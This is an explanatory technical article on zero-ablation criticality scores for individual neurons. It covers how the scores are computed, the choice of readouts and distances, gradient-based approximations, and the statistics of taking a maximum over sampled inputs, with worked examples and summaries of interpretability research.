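# Zero-ablation criticality scores for single neurons

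## What a neuron is and what it means to switch one off

A criticality score measures how much a trained neural network depends on one of its neurons. To compute it, a researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero, runs the network on a set of inputs, and records how much a chosen quantity, inside the network or at its output, differs from its normal value. The score is the largest difference across the inputs. The method is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. Its logic comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long inferred what part of the brain does from what an animal or a patient can no longer do without it.

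### Neurons, activations and output vectors

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer, and a neuron is a single unit in one of those layers. It has a weight for each incoming number, set during training. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by its weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result, a single number, is the neuron's activation. The textbook function is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A ReLU neuron's activation is therefore always zero or positive, and people say that the neuron "fires" on inputs where its activation is high.

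Each neuron also has an output vector, a second list of weights that stays the same for every input. The network multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the next representation, which is the list of numbers the network holds at the following stage. For example, a neuron whose output vector is (2, 0, −1) adds (6, 0, −3) when its activation is 3 and nothing when its activation is 0. The neuron affects the rest of the network only through this addition, so setting its activation to zero switches it off completely.

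In *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) write a plain layer of this kind as W_out ReLU(W_in x), where x is the incoming list of numbers. Each row of the matrix W_in holds one neuron's incoming weights, and each column of W_out is one neuron's output vector.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running representation at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the architecture. Each layer has two parts that add to the stream. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each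 position separately. Because their outputs are added to the stream, what an early layer contributes can affect any later component, not only the next one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this to explain why even distant layers have connections.

The neurons of a transformer are the hidden units of its MLPs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 458,752 of them. Each neuron produces one activation per token, so a page of text yields hundreds per neuron.

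Many of these models use SwiGLU neurons, which are slightly more complicated than ReLU neurons. A SwiGLU neuron has two lists of incoming weights, so it computes two weighted sums from the residual stream, a gate value g and a second value u. Its activation is Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)). Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. Shazeer proposed SwiGLU in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

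Activations can therefore be strongly negative. With g = 3 and u = −2, the activation is about −5.7, so the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. With g = −1 and u = −2, the two minus signs cancel and the activation is only about 0.54.

Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data. The neuron's output vector closely matches the model's internal direction for the word "again". From the weights alone, they expected mostly positive activations. But 67.7% of its activations combined a positive gate with a negative second value, which makes the activation negative, so the neuron pushes away from "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both values were negative 17.34% of the time, and this was the only case in which the strongest activations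 came where "again" was a likely next word, as after "once". Setting this neuron to zero would remove a push towards "again" in some sentences and a push against it in others.

### What can change at the output

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at each position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

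The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. If switching off a neuron cuts the probability of the right token from 1/4 to 1/8, the loss on that token rises from about 1.39 to 2.08, and the perplexity for that token alone rises from 4 to 8.

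Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's full probability distributions over the next token with and without the neuron. For each possible token, it takes the logarithm of the original probability divided by the probability without the neuron, weights this by the original probability, and sums the results. The sum is zero only if the distributions are identical, so KL divergence also detects changes that don't affect the loss, such as probability moving from one wrong token to another.

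Any of these can serve as the readout, the quantity whose change the researcher measures. The residual stream at a chosen layer can also be the readout, in which case the change is a distance between two vectors. The choice matters because a large shift in an internal representation can leave every predicted word unchanged.

### Ablation, and why watching is not enough

Switching off a component to see what happens is called ablation. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, trace the word to the selective removal or destruction of brain tissue, a research technique more than two hundred years old. They applied ablation to a network that steers a robot as it guides a metal loop along a curved wire. They divided the neurons of the second-to-last layer into ten groups, set all weights and biases to zero in one group at a time, and compared the steering commands with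 those of the intact network. Only a few removals changed the commands much, and none completely destroyed the network's ability to carry out an action.

Researchers studying language models more often replace activations and leave the weights unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the common replacements: zero, the average over a set of inputs, the original value plus random noise, or the value from a different input. Zero ablation is the simplest of these. The rest of the network runs as usual, so every later layer computes its output from the altered representation.

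(Machine-learning papers also contain "ablation studies" of another sort, in which the designers of a system remove a module to show that it improved performance. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) separates that habit from the neuroscience-inspired kind, which aims to find out how a trained model works.)

Recording when a neuron fires does not show whether the firing has any effect. The neuron's output vector may be tiny, later layers may not use that direction, or a second neuron may cancel the first. Two neurons may also fire on exactly the same inputs while only one of them affects the answer. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain recordings. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques in animals, researchers usually first find brain activity that accompanies a behaviour, then interfere with that region and check that the behaviour changes.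 The inference is stronger if the damage impairs one ability and spares another (a dissociation), and stronger still if damage elsewhere has the opposite pattern (a double dissociation).

Single neurons are far easier to ablate in artificial networks than in brains. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) points out that technical constraints make it difficult to ablate single neurons in living tissue, whereas in an artificial network a researcher can measure both what a unit responds to and how much removing it reduces performance. The researcher can also restore the neuron exactly before ablating the next one.

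Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, did this exhaustively with a very small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The intact network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. Silencing either of two input neurons lowered the score substantially, silencing most of the others had almost no effect, and silencing two of them improved the score. Such results call for caution, because a neuron that looked nearly irrelevant when silenced alone proved the most influential once they averaged its effect over many combinations of simultaneous lesions. Silencing a single neuron does test its causal effect, but only while the rest of the network is intact.

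A further difficulty with watching neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to inputs with no obvious connection. This turned much of the field away from neurons for years. The most famous example, from an image model, fires both for cat faces and for the fronts of cars, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) was among the first papers to draw attention to such cases. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, additional models that re-express a network's activations as a longer list of (ideally) cleaner features. In 2026 interest returned to single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control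 how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and that such behaviour can be described about as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) all argue that neurons are easier to understand than the field had assumed. The last two base this largely on studying how a neuron affects the rest of the model as well as what activates it.

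### What the score asks, and what else "criticality" means

A neuron's criticality score is the largest change in a readout, over a set of inputs, when that neuron is zero-ablated. It measures how much the network depends on the neuron in the worst case among those inputs. A high score means that ablating the neuron changes the readout a lot on at least one input. A low score means that no input in the set produced a large change. It doesn't show that the neuron is unimportant, because the set may lack an input on which the neuron matters.

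Neither result identifies what the neuron computes. In the standard cautionary example, recounted by Fakhar and Hilgetag, Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and found some whose loss stopped particular video games from starting. Each of these transistors carried out a simple operation that was not specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call them the transistors for those games.

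The measure seems to have no agreed founding paper, and its name is also used for other measures. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) performs nearly the same operation, replacing one neuron's activation with zero and recording the change in accuracy and loss, but calls the result the neuron's causal effect. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) uses "criticality" in a slightly different sense. It ranks neurons by how much their activations shift under small perturbations, then masks more and more of the top-ranked ones until perplexity rises past a threshold. This identifies a critical set of neurons rather than giving each neuron a score. *AX-DBN* (2019), which concerns low-power hardware, computes a neuron's "criticality score" from derivatives of the loss over training samples, without switching any neurons off, to decide which neurons can tolerate less precise arithmetic.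 Numbers from these papers are therefore not comparable.

Physicists and neuroscientists use "criticality" in a different sense. They call a system critical when it operates near a phase transition, a boundary between two qualitatively different kinds of behaviour. Erdi and Ribeiro (2026), in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, describe the hypothesis that brains work close to the boundary between ordered stability and disordered chaos, where they would be most sensitive to inputs and best at transmitting information. They call this hypothesis influential but still debated. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) applies the idea to artificial networks. When the connections are weak, activity stays small and local, and when they are too strong, it spreads through the whole network. At the critical point between the two, activity passes along in cascades that neither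 die out early nor grow out of control.

Criticality in this sense is a property of a whole network's dynamics, so a single neuron has no criticality value. A network could be far from any phase transition and still contain a neuron that it cannot work without. The two senses of the term occasionally appear in the same paper. *Criticality-Constrained Iterative Pruning for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Networks via Combined Importance Scoring* (2026), a paper on shrinking networks by deleting parts of them, starts from the physics of brain activity and then reports a "criticality cliff" in the importance scores of individual neurons.

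## Computing the score, step by step

In symbols, the criticality score of neuron i is

C_i = max over x in X of d(h(x), h′_i(x))

X is the set of inputs, h(x) is the readout when the network runs normally on input x, and h′_i(x) is the readout on the same input when neuron i's activation is zero. The function d measures the distance between the two. The procedure is:

1. Run the intact network on an input and record the readout.
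2. Run it again on the same input, but set the neuron's activation to zero at the chosen token positions and let every later layer recompute its output.
3. Measure the distance between the two readouts.
4. Repeat for every input in X and keep the largest distance, along with the input that produced it.

A neuron in a transformer has one activation per token, so the second step requires choosing which positions to zero. Zeroing every position removes the neuron's entire effect on that text. Zeroing only the last position keeps the neuron's earlier contributions, which attention may carry forward to the prediction. Zeroing one position at a time shows where the neuron matters, but requires a separate run for each position. The same neuron can get very different scores depending on the choice.

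### The change at the neuron's own layer

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) shows in its equations that zero ablation removes one neuron's term from the MLP's output. Just after the layer, the representation has therefore changed by exactly the neuron's activation times its output vector. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the original and ablated representations is |a_i(x)| × ‖w_i‖, where a_i(x) is the activation and ‖w_i‖ is the length of the output vector. If several positions are ablated, the total squared distance is the sum of the squared distances at each position. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) derives the same result for sparse autoencoder features, whose directions have length 1, so the size of the change depends only on the activations.

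A researcher can compute this version of the score for all neurons at once from clean runs, without ablating anything, so it doesn't measure whether the rest of the network uses what a neuron adds. Measuring that requires a readout later in the network. A neuron with a long output vector gets a high score even if that vector has no effect on any later layer.

For example, suppose a layer has three neurons, X contains four inputs, and the representation after the layer is the sum of what the three neurons add.

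| Neuron | Activations on the four inputs | Output vector | Largest Euclidean change | Average Euclidean change | Largest relative change | Largest cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 5 | (0, 1) | 5 | 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2 | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.0007 |

B scores five times as high as A by the Euclidean maximum, although it is inactive on three out of four inputs. Their scores are nearly equal by the average. C has twice A's activation on every input but still scores lowest, because its output vector is a tenth as long as A's.

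The last two columns use relative distance and cosine distance. Relative distance divides the change by the length of the original representation, which is (1.2, 0) on the first three inputs and (1.2, 5) on the fourth. Removing A takes away 1 out of 1.2, and removing B takes away 5 out of about 5.14, so B's lead almost disappears. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it measures only changes in direction. On the first three inputs, removing A shortens the representation from (1.2, 0) to (0.2, 0) without changing its direction, so the cosine distance is zero.

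One argument for using the cosine in transformers is that some models, such as Llama, rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention and MLP block, so the next block would receive the same input from (1.2, 0) as from (0.2, 0). But length still matters, because the stream itself stays shorter, and whatever later layers add to it then counts for more. Euclidean distance can exaggerate the importance of neurons in layers with longer representations.

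### Choosing a later readout

Removing the neuron changes the final representation, after the last layer, in two ways. Later layers compute different outputs, and the residual stream no longer carries the neuron's own vector to the end. A large distance there can therefore come from changes in later computation or just from the missing vector.

Logits are closer to the model's behaviour, but Euclidean distance between two sets of logits can mislead. Adding 10 to every logit produces a large distance but leaves all the probabilities the same. A logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, avoids this. Probabilities can understate a change in the logits because they flatten out near 0 and 1. With two possible answers, raising the right one's logit by 1 moves its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.99 to 0.996. *Towards Best Practices of Activation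 Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared probability, logit difference and KL divergence as measures of a component's importance, and found the results sensitive to such choices.

Studies of single neurons differ just as much. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) replaces each neuron's activation with its mean and measures the absolute change in loss, averaged over 25,088 tokens of web text. Most neurons had almost no effect, and a small group had a large effect on rare tokens. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) zeroes the weights of each neuron in turn and measures accuracy on a test set. Accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes only when a prediction flips between right and wrong.

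A narrower option is to measure the representation along one direction that stands for a concept. In the example above, the projection onto (1, 0) changes by at most 1 without A, by 0.2 without C, and not at all without B, the neuron with the highest Euclidean score.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such projections in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* to study how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct expresses emotion. They prompted the model to respond to 480 short event descriptions with each of six emotions and recorded the representation at the last token. For each event, they subtracted the average over the six emotions to remove what the responses had in common. They then averaged over events to get one direction per emotion at each layer. A neuron's contribution is its activation times the component of its output vector along that direction, which is the same-layer calculation restricted to one direction.

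They ranked neurons by average contribution, zeroed the top k in every layer at the last token of new prompts, and summed the projections over all layers. The total dropped sharply at k = 2 and again at k = 4, then changed little up to k = 128. They concluded that a few neurons dominate the expression of emotion. However, they had picked the neurons that add most to the projection, so zeroing them necessarily causes much of the drop at their own layers. Only an additional drop in later layers would be evidence that the model uses these neurons, and a sum over layers doesn't separate that out.

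In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) instead measured the probabilities of chosen words. They zeroed one neuron at a time in GPT-2 large and summed the absolute changes in log-probability over a list of target words, such as hateful terms. To save computation, they first averaged the final representations of 2,000 hateful sentences into one vector and fed it to the model as input. This requires one forward pass per neuron, rather than one per neuron for each sentence.

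Averaging the sentences before ablating anything can hide a neuron that matters a great deal for one sentence, and it makes it impossible to take a maximum over inputs. Kavuri and colleagues also convert the output of the neuron's own layer directly into word probabilities, skipping the later layers. Their score therefore measures how the neuron's output vector directly affects the target words, and misses any effect through later attention or MLP layers.

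### The cost of exact scores, and the gradient shortcut

An exact calculation takes one clean run per input, plus one ablated run per neuron per input. For the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a modest 1,000 inputs, that is about 459 million ablated runs. A researcher can reuse the clean results for layers before the neuron, which ablation doesn't affect, and process many ablations in parallel, but the number of neuron-input combinations stays the same. Treating each token position separately takes far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron positions in *AtP* for a single 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B.

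The usual shortcut is attribution patching, which estimates the effect from the gradient, the rate at which the readout changes as the activation changes. One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons. If the readout were a straight-line function of the activation a, setting the activation to zero would change the readout by −a × gradient. For an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.2, the estimate is −1. For replacement values other than zero, researchers multiply the gradient by the replacement activation minus the original. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to every MLP neuron, using pairs of inputs such as "key" and "keys". A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the prediction is sensitive to that difference.

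The shortcut doesn't work directly with the distance d in the criticality formula, because d is at its minimum, zero, at the neuron's normal activation. KL divergence has a gradient of zero there, so the estimate would be zero for every neuron. Euclidean distance generally has a kink there, so it has no gradient. Researchers need a readout that can increase or decrease, such as a logit, a loss or a projection. They can then take the absolute value of the estimated change.

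### Do the estimates match real ablation?

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested the straight-line assumption on seven language models. They raised and lowered the activations of randomly chosen neurons in steps of 0.2 and recorded the probability of the correct answer to factual questions. They called a neuron linear if the correlation between activation and probability was at least 0.95 within a range of ±2. Between 92% and 97% of neurons were linear in six of the models, but only 65% were in Qwen2.5-7B.

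The fit got worse over wider ranges, so the shortcut is likely to be least accurate on inputs with the largest activations, where setting the activation to zero changes it the most. Because the score is based on a maximum, these tend to be the inputs that determine it.

Zhao and colleagues also compared ordinary gradients with the slopes they had measured. The average correlation was 0.961 for their sizes but −0.429 when signs were included. The negative correlation is strange, because the gradient and slope should be equal for a nearly straight line. The cause may be the way they assign signs to the shifts, since multiplying each gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation brought the correlation to between 0.59 and 1.00. A criticality score uses only the size of a change, so the relevant correlation here is 0.961.

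In the most direct test for neurons, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimates with real interventions one component at a time. For neuron activations, the median error was 4.3% in Pythia-410M and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B, two small open language models. For the weighted sums that go into the activation function, it was around 35% in both models, because that function still lies between the change and the output. These interventions replaced activations with values from an altered text. When Zhang and Wang replaced them with zero instead, in a check on attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer), median errors ranged from 9% to 19%. Zero ablation may therefore produce somewhat larger errors for neuron activations than the 4.3% and 6.2% reported here.

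Agreement is much poorer for larger components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that, for connections between components, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the real effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation across the layers of π0.5, a model that controls robots (r = 0.089). This fits the results for neurons, because removing one neuron is usually a small change, and a straight line approximates small changes well.

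Even when the median is good, the estimates for particular components can be seriously wrong. Kramár and colleagues describe how a component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. A slight error in estimating the indirect effect can then make the total look orders of magnitude too small. In one of Zhang and Wang's examples, an attention head in GPT-2 with the seventh-largest real effect ranked 27th by estimated effect. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the candidates by their estimates and then actually patching the top ones. This removes components that only looked important, but a component ranked far down the list may never be tested.

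Zhang and Wang improve the estimates by adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes along the way. This cut the error by 56–67% for the weighted sums, but by only 2–7% for activations, where there was less to correct. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components carry most of the error. It measures those components exactly and uses the results to correct the estimates for the rest.

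Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the gradient at several points between zero and the actual activation. If only one neuron's activation varies and the points are close enough together, the method gives the real effect of zeroing that neuron. But calculating this separately for each neuron takes a lot of computation, and varying many neurons at once mixes their effects. Arora and colleagues obtained better results with RelP, which needs less computation. RelP treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for the input at hand, then takes a single backward pass. Their version of integrated gradients takes ten. When no matching pair of inputs is available, the score is the activation times RelP's modified gradient, with zero as the baseline.

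With RelP, about 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two token positions twice) were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and ablating them removed almost all of it. The test shows that the method finds a group of neurons that matters, but not that each neuron's score equals the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, used a similar group test to audit seven ways of ranking neurons. By "neuron" they mean a row of any weight matrix in the attention or MLP layers, a broader definition than usual. For each method, they zeroed the 30% of rows ranked least important in Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity. If the ranking is good, zeroing those rows should not raise perplexity much.

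| Ranking method | Rank correlation between 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after removing the "least important" 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda (weight size times input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (related to RelP) | 0.913 | 830.4 |

The two most reproducible rankings were by far the worst, so getting the same list from a new sample of text is poor evidence that the neurons on it matter. The failure of average activation also supports the point about same-layer readouts, since both leave out what the rest of the network does with a neuron's output.

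Eswar and colleagues then used the methods to find rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation each found a set that worked, but the two sets shared few rows. Removing random rows from the same layers did not make the model refuse these requests. So two rankings can disagree about individual rows and both pass a causal test, if different sets of rows can produce the same behaviour.

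### Older criticality scores and the origin of the maximum

The criticality formula combines standard parts: zero ablation, a distance and a maximum. Earlier scores with the same name combine different ones.

In approximate computing, where engineers save power by allowing small errors in arithmetic, a neuron is critical if random noise in its activation seriously harms the network's performance. Two early frameworks, AxNN and ApproxANN, estimated this from the gradient of the classification error. *AX-DBN* follows them but uses a different loss. It averages the absolute gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation over the training samples, then divides by the layer's average, so a score of 2 means twice the layer's typical sensitivity. The formula doesn't include the activation itself, so a neuron that is always at zero can have a high score because a small error in its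 activation would matter, even though zero ablation wouldn't change anything. *Criticality-Constrained Iterative Pruning for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Networks via Combined Importance Scoring* also uses an averaged gradient, but with respect to a neuron's outgoing weights.

In *Neural Criticality*, Diviš and Hrúz used a method closer to the present procedure. They wanted to check image classifiers against car safety standards, which require engineers to know where a single failure could make the whole system fail. They treated each convolutional filter (a small pattern detector applied across the whole image) as a neuron, set its weights to zero and ran the image again. If the predicted class stays the same, the score is the drop in the network's confidence. If another class wins with a confidence p below 0.5, the score is 1/(1 − p), which lies between 1 and 2. If p is at least 0.5,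 the score is 2.

Diviš and Hrúz applied this to four standard networks, with 150 images each of street signs and mountain bikes. In MobileNetV2, a compact network, the most critical filters were concentrated in layers that compress the representation, especially early ones. Removing some filters made the network more confident in the right answer. Diviš and Hrúz called these filters "anti-critical" and suggested that it might be possible to delete them altogether. They give the score's range as 0 to 2 beside the formula but as −1 to 2 in the conclusion, and only the second range includes the negative scores that anti-critical filters need. A score based on distance can't identify anti-critical neurons, because it is positive whether ablation helps or harms. To tell the two apart, a researcher also has to record a signed readout, such as the change in loss.

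Diviš and Hrúz summarised their scores over images by the mean and standard deviation. Using the maximum instead has precedents in other work. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* describes a study in which researchers ablated single neurons and took the maximum drop in accuracy over classes. *SiPPing Neural Networks* (2019), a method for deleting weights, defines a weight's "empirical sensitivity" as its largest relative contribution over a set of data points, and *Provable Filter Pruning for Efficient Neural Networks* (2019) extends the idea to whole neurons. Neither method ablates anything to calculate the score.

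The closest relative is a theoretical bound from *When Neurons Fail* (2017) on how far a network's output can move, over all possible inputs, when some neurons crash and stop contributing. Such a crash amounts to zero ablation. For a network with one hidden layer and activations of at most 1, the worst case is the number of crashed neurons times the largest outgoing weight, and it occurs when an input drives all of those neurons close to 1. With a single neuron, this is again the largest activation times the output weight. The bound is calculated from the weights because no experiment could measure the worst case directly. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) point out in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* that nobody can gather all the possible inputs. A measured criticality score is therefore only a lower limit on the largest change that ablating the neuron could cause.

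## Taking the maximum over inputs

A neuron can matter a great deal on rare inputs and not at all on the rest. In the three-neuron example, neuron B fires only on the last of the four inputs. Its average change (1.25) is close to neuron A's (1) only because the example has so few inputs. If B fired on one input in 10,000, its average would be 0.0005 and a ranking by averages would put it far below A, although removing it would still change the representation by 5 whenever it fired.

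The maximum stays at 5 no matter how rare the trigger is, as long as the sample contains it. Without the fourth input, B's score falls from 5 to 0, the same score as a neuron that never fires.

If a trigger has frequency p and a researcher draws n inputs independently, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, this is about 37%. To reduce it to 5%, the researcher needs about 30,000 inputs, or roughly 3/p. The table applies this to versions of B that fire at different rates. It also gives the 99.9th percentile, the level that the top one in a thousand inputs reach.

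| How often B fires | Average change | 99.9th percentile | Maximum, if the sample has a trigger | Chance that 10,000 inputs have none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 5 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0 | 5 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | 0 | 5 | 99% |

These misses add up in a large network. If 1% of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had triggers that appeared in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, a sample of 10,000 inputs would miss the triggers for about 1,700 of those neurons. For text, this calculation underestimates the misses because tokens from the same document aren't independent. Ten thousand tokens from twenty documents cover far fewer subjects than the same number from separate documents.

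### Which inputs to sample

Even a larger sample of ordinary text may miss the true maximum. Tigges and colleagues used short descriptions of neurons to generate text that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The change at a neuron's own layer is proportional to its activation, so a maximum taken over that corpus would have been too low for these neurons.

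Someone using the score to delete neurons without harming everyday performance can reasonably ignore inputs that almost never occur, but someone worried about unexpected behaviour can't. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Tigges and colleagues, argues that the choice of texts is of "paramount importance" because the point of interpretability is to predict what models do in new situations. The post suggests testing on random strings of words, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and glitch tokens (odd vocabulary entries that can make a model behave strangely). It reports no experiments, but the list is a good start for a criticality test because a neuron that is inactive on web text might well fire on one of these inputs.

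### What theory can guarantee

Methods for shrinking networks use a maximum so that their scores hold for new data. *SiPPing Neural Networks* takes the maximum over data points so that a weight's score also approximates its importance on inputs outside the sample. Earlier theory used the largest value over all possible inputs, which nobody can measure. *Provable Filter Pruning for Efficient Neural Networks* replaces this with the largest value in a small random sample, and proves that the sample is enough under an assumption about how often a neuron comes close to its true maximum.

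The assumption has two constants, K and K′. The probability that a random input gives a value of at most 1/K of the true maximum must be no more than e^(−1/K′), so inputs that bring the neuron within a factor of K of its maximum can't be too rare. The required sample size is then K′ × ln(2 × N₁ × N₂ / δ), where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neurons in two neighbouring layers and δ is the accepted probability of failure.

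K′ is small for many neurons. But if B fires on one input in 10,000, the probability of a value near zero is 0.9999, so K′ has to be about 10,000. With 1,000 neurons in each layer and δ = 0.05, the guarantee then requires about 175,000 inputs. So the theory justifies a small sample only for neurons without rare triggers, but the main reason to take a maximum is to find rare triggers.

The alternative is a worst-case bound, which requires no sampling. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's *When Neurons Fail* uses one to calculate how many crashed neurons a network can tolerate. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has to stay within ε of the correct output, and is within ε′ when intact. If no activation exceeds 1 and the largest output weight is w, the network can lose (ε − ε′)/w neurons, rounded down. With ε = 0.10, ε′ = 0.04 and w = 0.02, it can lose three.

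The bound grows very quickly with more layers. Each later layer multiplies the possible error by its number of working neurons, its largest incoming weight and K, here the steepest slope of the activation function (1/4 for the standard sigmoid). Suppose one first-layer neuron crashes in a sigmoid network with three layers of 1,000 neurons and a largest weight of 0.1 throughout. Each of the two later layers multiplies the possible error by 1/4 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 25, and the last weight multiplies it by 0.1. The resulting bound is 62.5, although the network's output should lie between 0 and 1. The bound is valid but doesn't help identify which neurons matter.

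In their later paper, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui acknowledged that worst-case bounds can be too pessimistic. They compared three measures of the error after a given number of crashes: the average over all inputs and all combinations of crashed neurons, the average over inputs of the worst combination, and the maximum over both. With a single crash, the third measure is the highest criticality score in the network. With more crashes, exhaustive testing is infeasible, since a chip with 150 neurons can lose 50 of them in about 2 × 10^40 ways.

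Later work on hardware faults studied random failures instead. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) derives a bound for small random crashes in networks where neighbouring neurons behave similarly, so that others can stand in for a lost neuron. According to *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), models trained without faults deteriorate as soon as faults appear, whereas models trained with faults lose almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeds the rate used in training. Neither result replaces a measured score for a particular neuron, but for an engineer who expects random faults, the average damage is more useful than the maximum.

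### How much influence comes from strong activations

The maximum would add little to the average if a neuron's effect came equally from all inputs. An early measurement suggested that strong activations matter more than others but account for only a minority of the total effect. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng zeroed each channel of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in turn. They defined a neuron's impact on an image as the average of the change in accuracy and the change in loss, each as a fraction of the network's total. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the neuron. "Top Impact" is the share of the neuron's total impact, ignoring signs, that comes from the top-ranked images.

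| Images with the strongest activations | Share of total impact, average over all layers |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% by activation has about 7.6 times the impact of an average image, but the top 10% together account for less than a third of the total impact. Impact is more concentrated in later layers, with the top 10% accounting for 12.4% of it in the first layer and 39.4% in the last group of layers. Ranking by activation puts images with a modest activation but a large effect in the lower part of the ranking. Ranking by impact, as a criticality score does, would therefore show more concentration.

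Tigges and colleagues obtained a much more concentrated result in November 2026 with the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer's MLP is divided into many smaller blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations but raised the loss by only 2.9%. They report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

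The set of zeroed neurons changed with every token, so this result doesn't mean that the model can do without 92.2% of its neurons. A neuron might be among the weakest on nearly all tokens but essential on a few, as neuron B is.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. Oikarinen and Weng removed one neuron at a time and added up the sizes of its effects, so small effects in opposite directions both counted in full. Tigges and colleagues removed thousands of weak activations at once, so such effects could cancel. The two studies also used very different networks.

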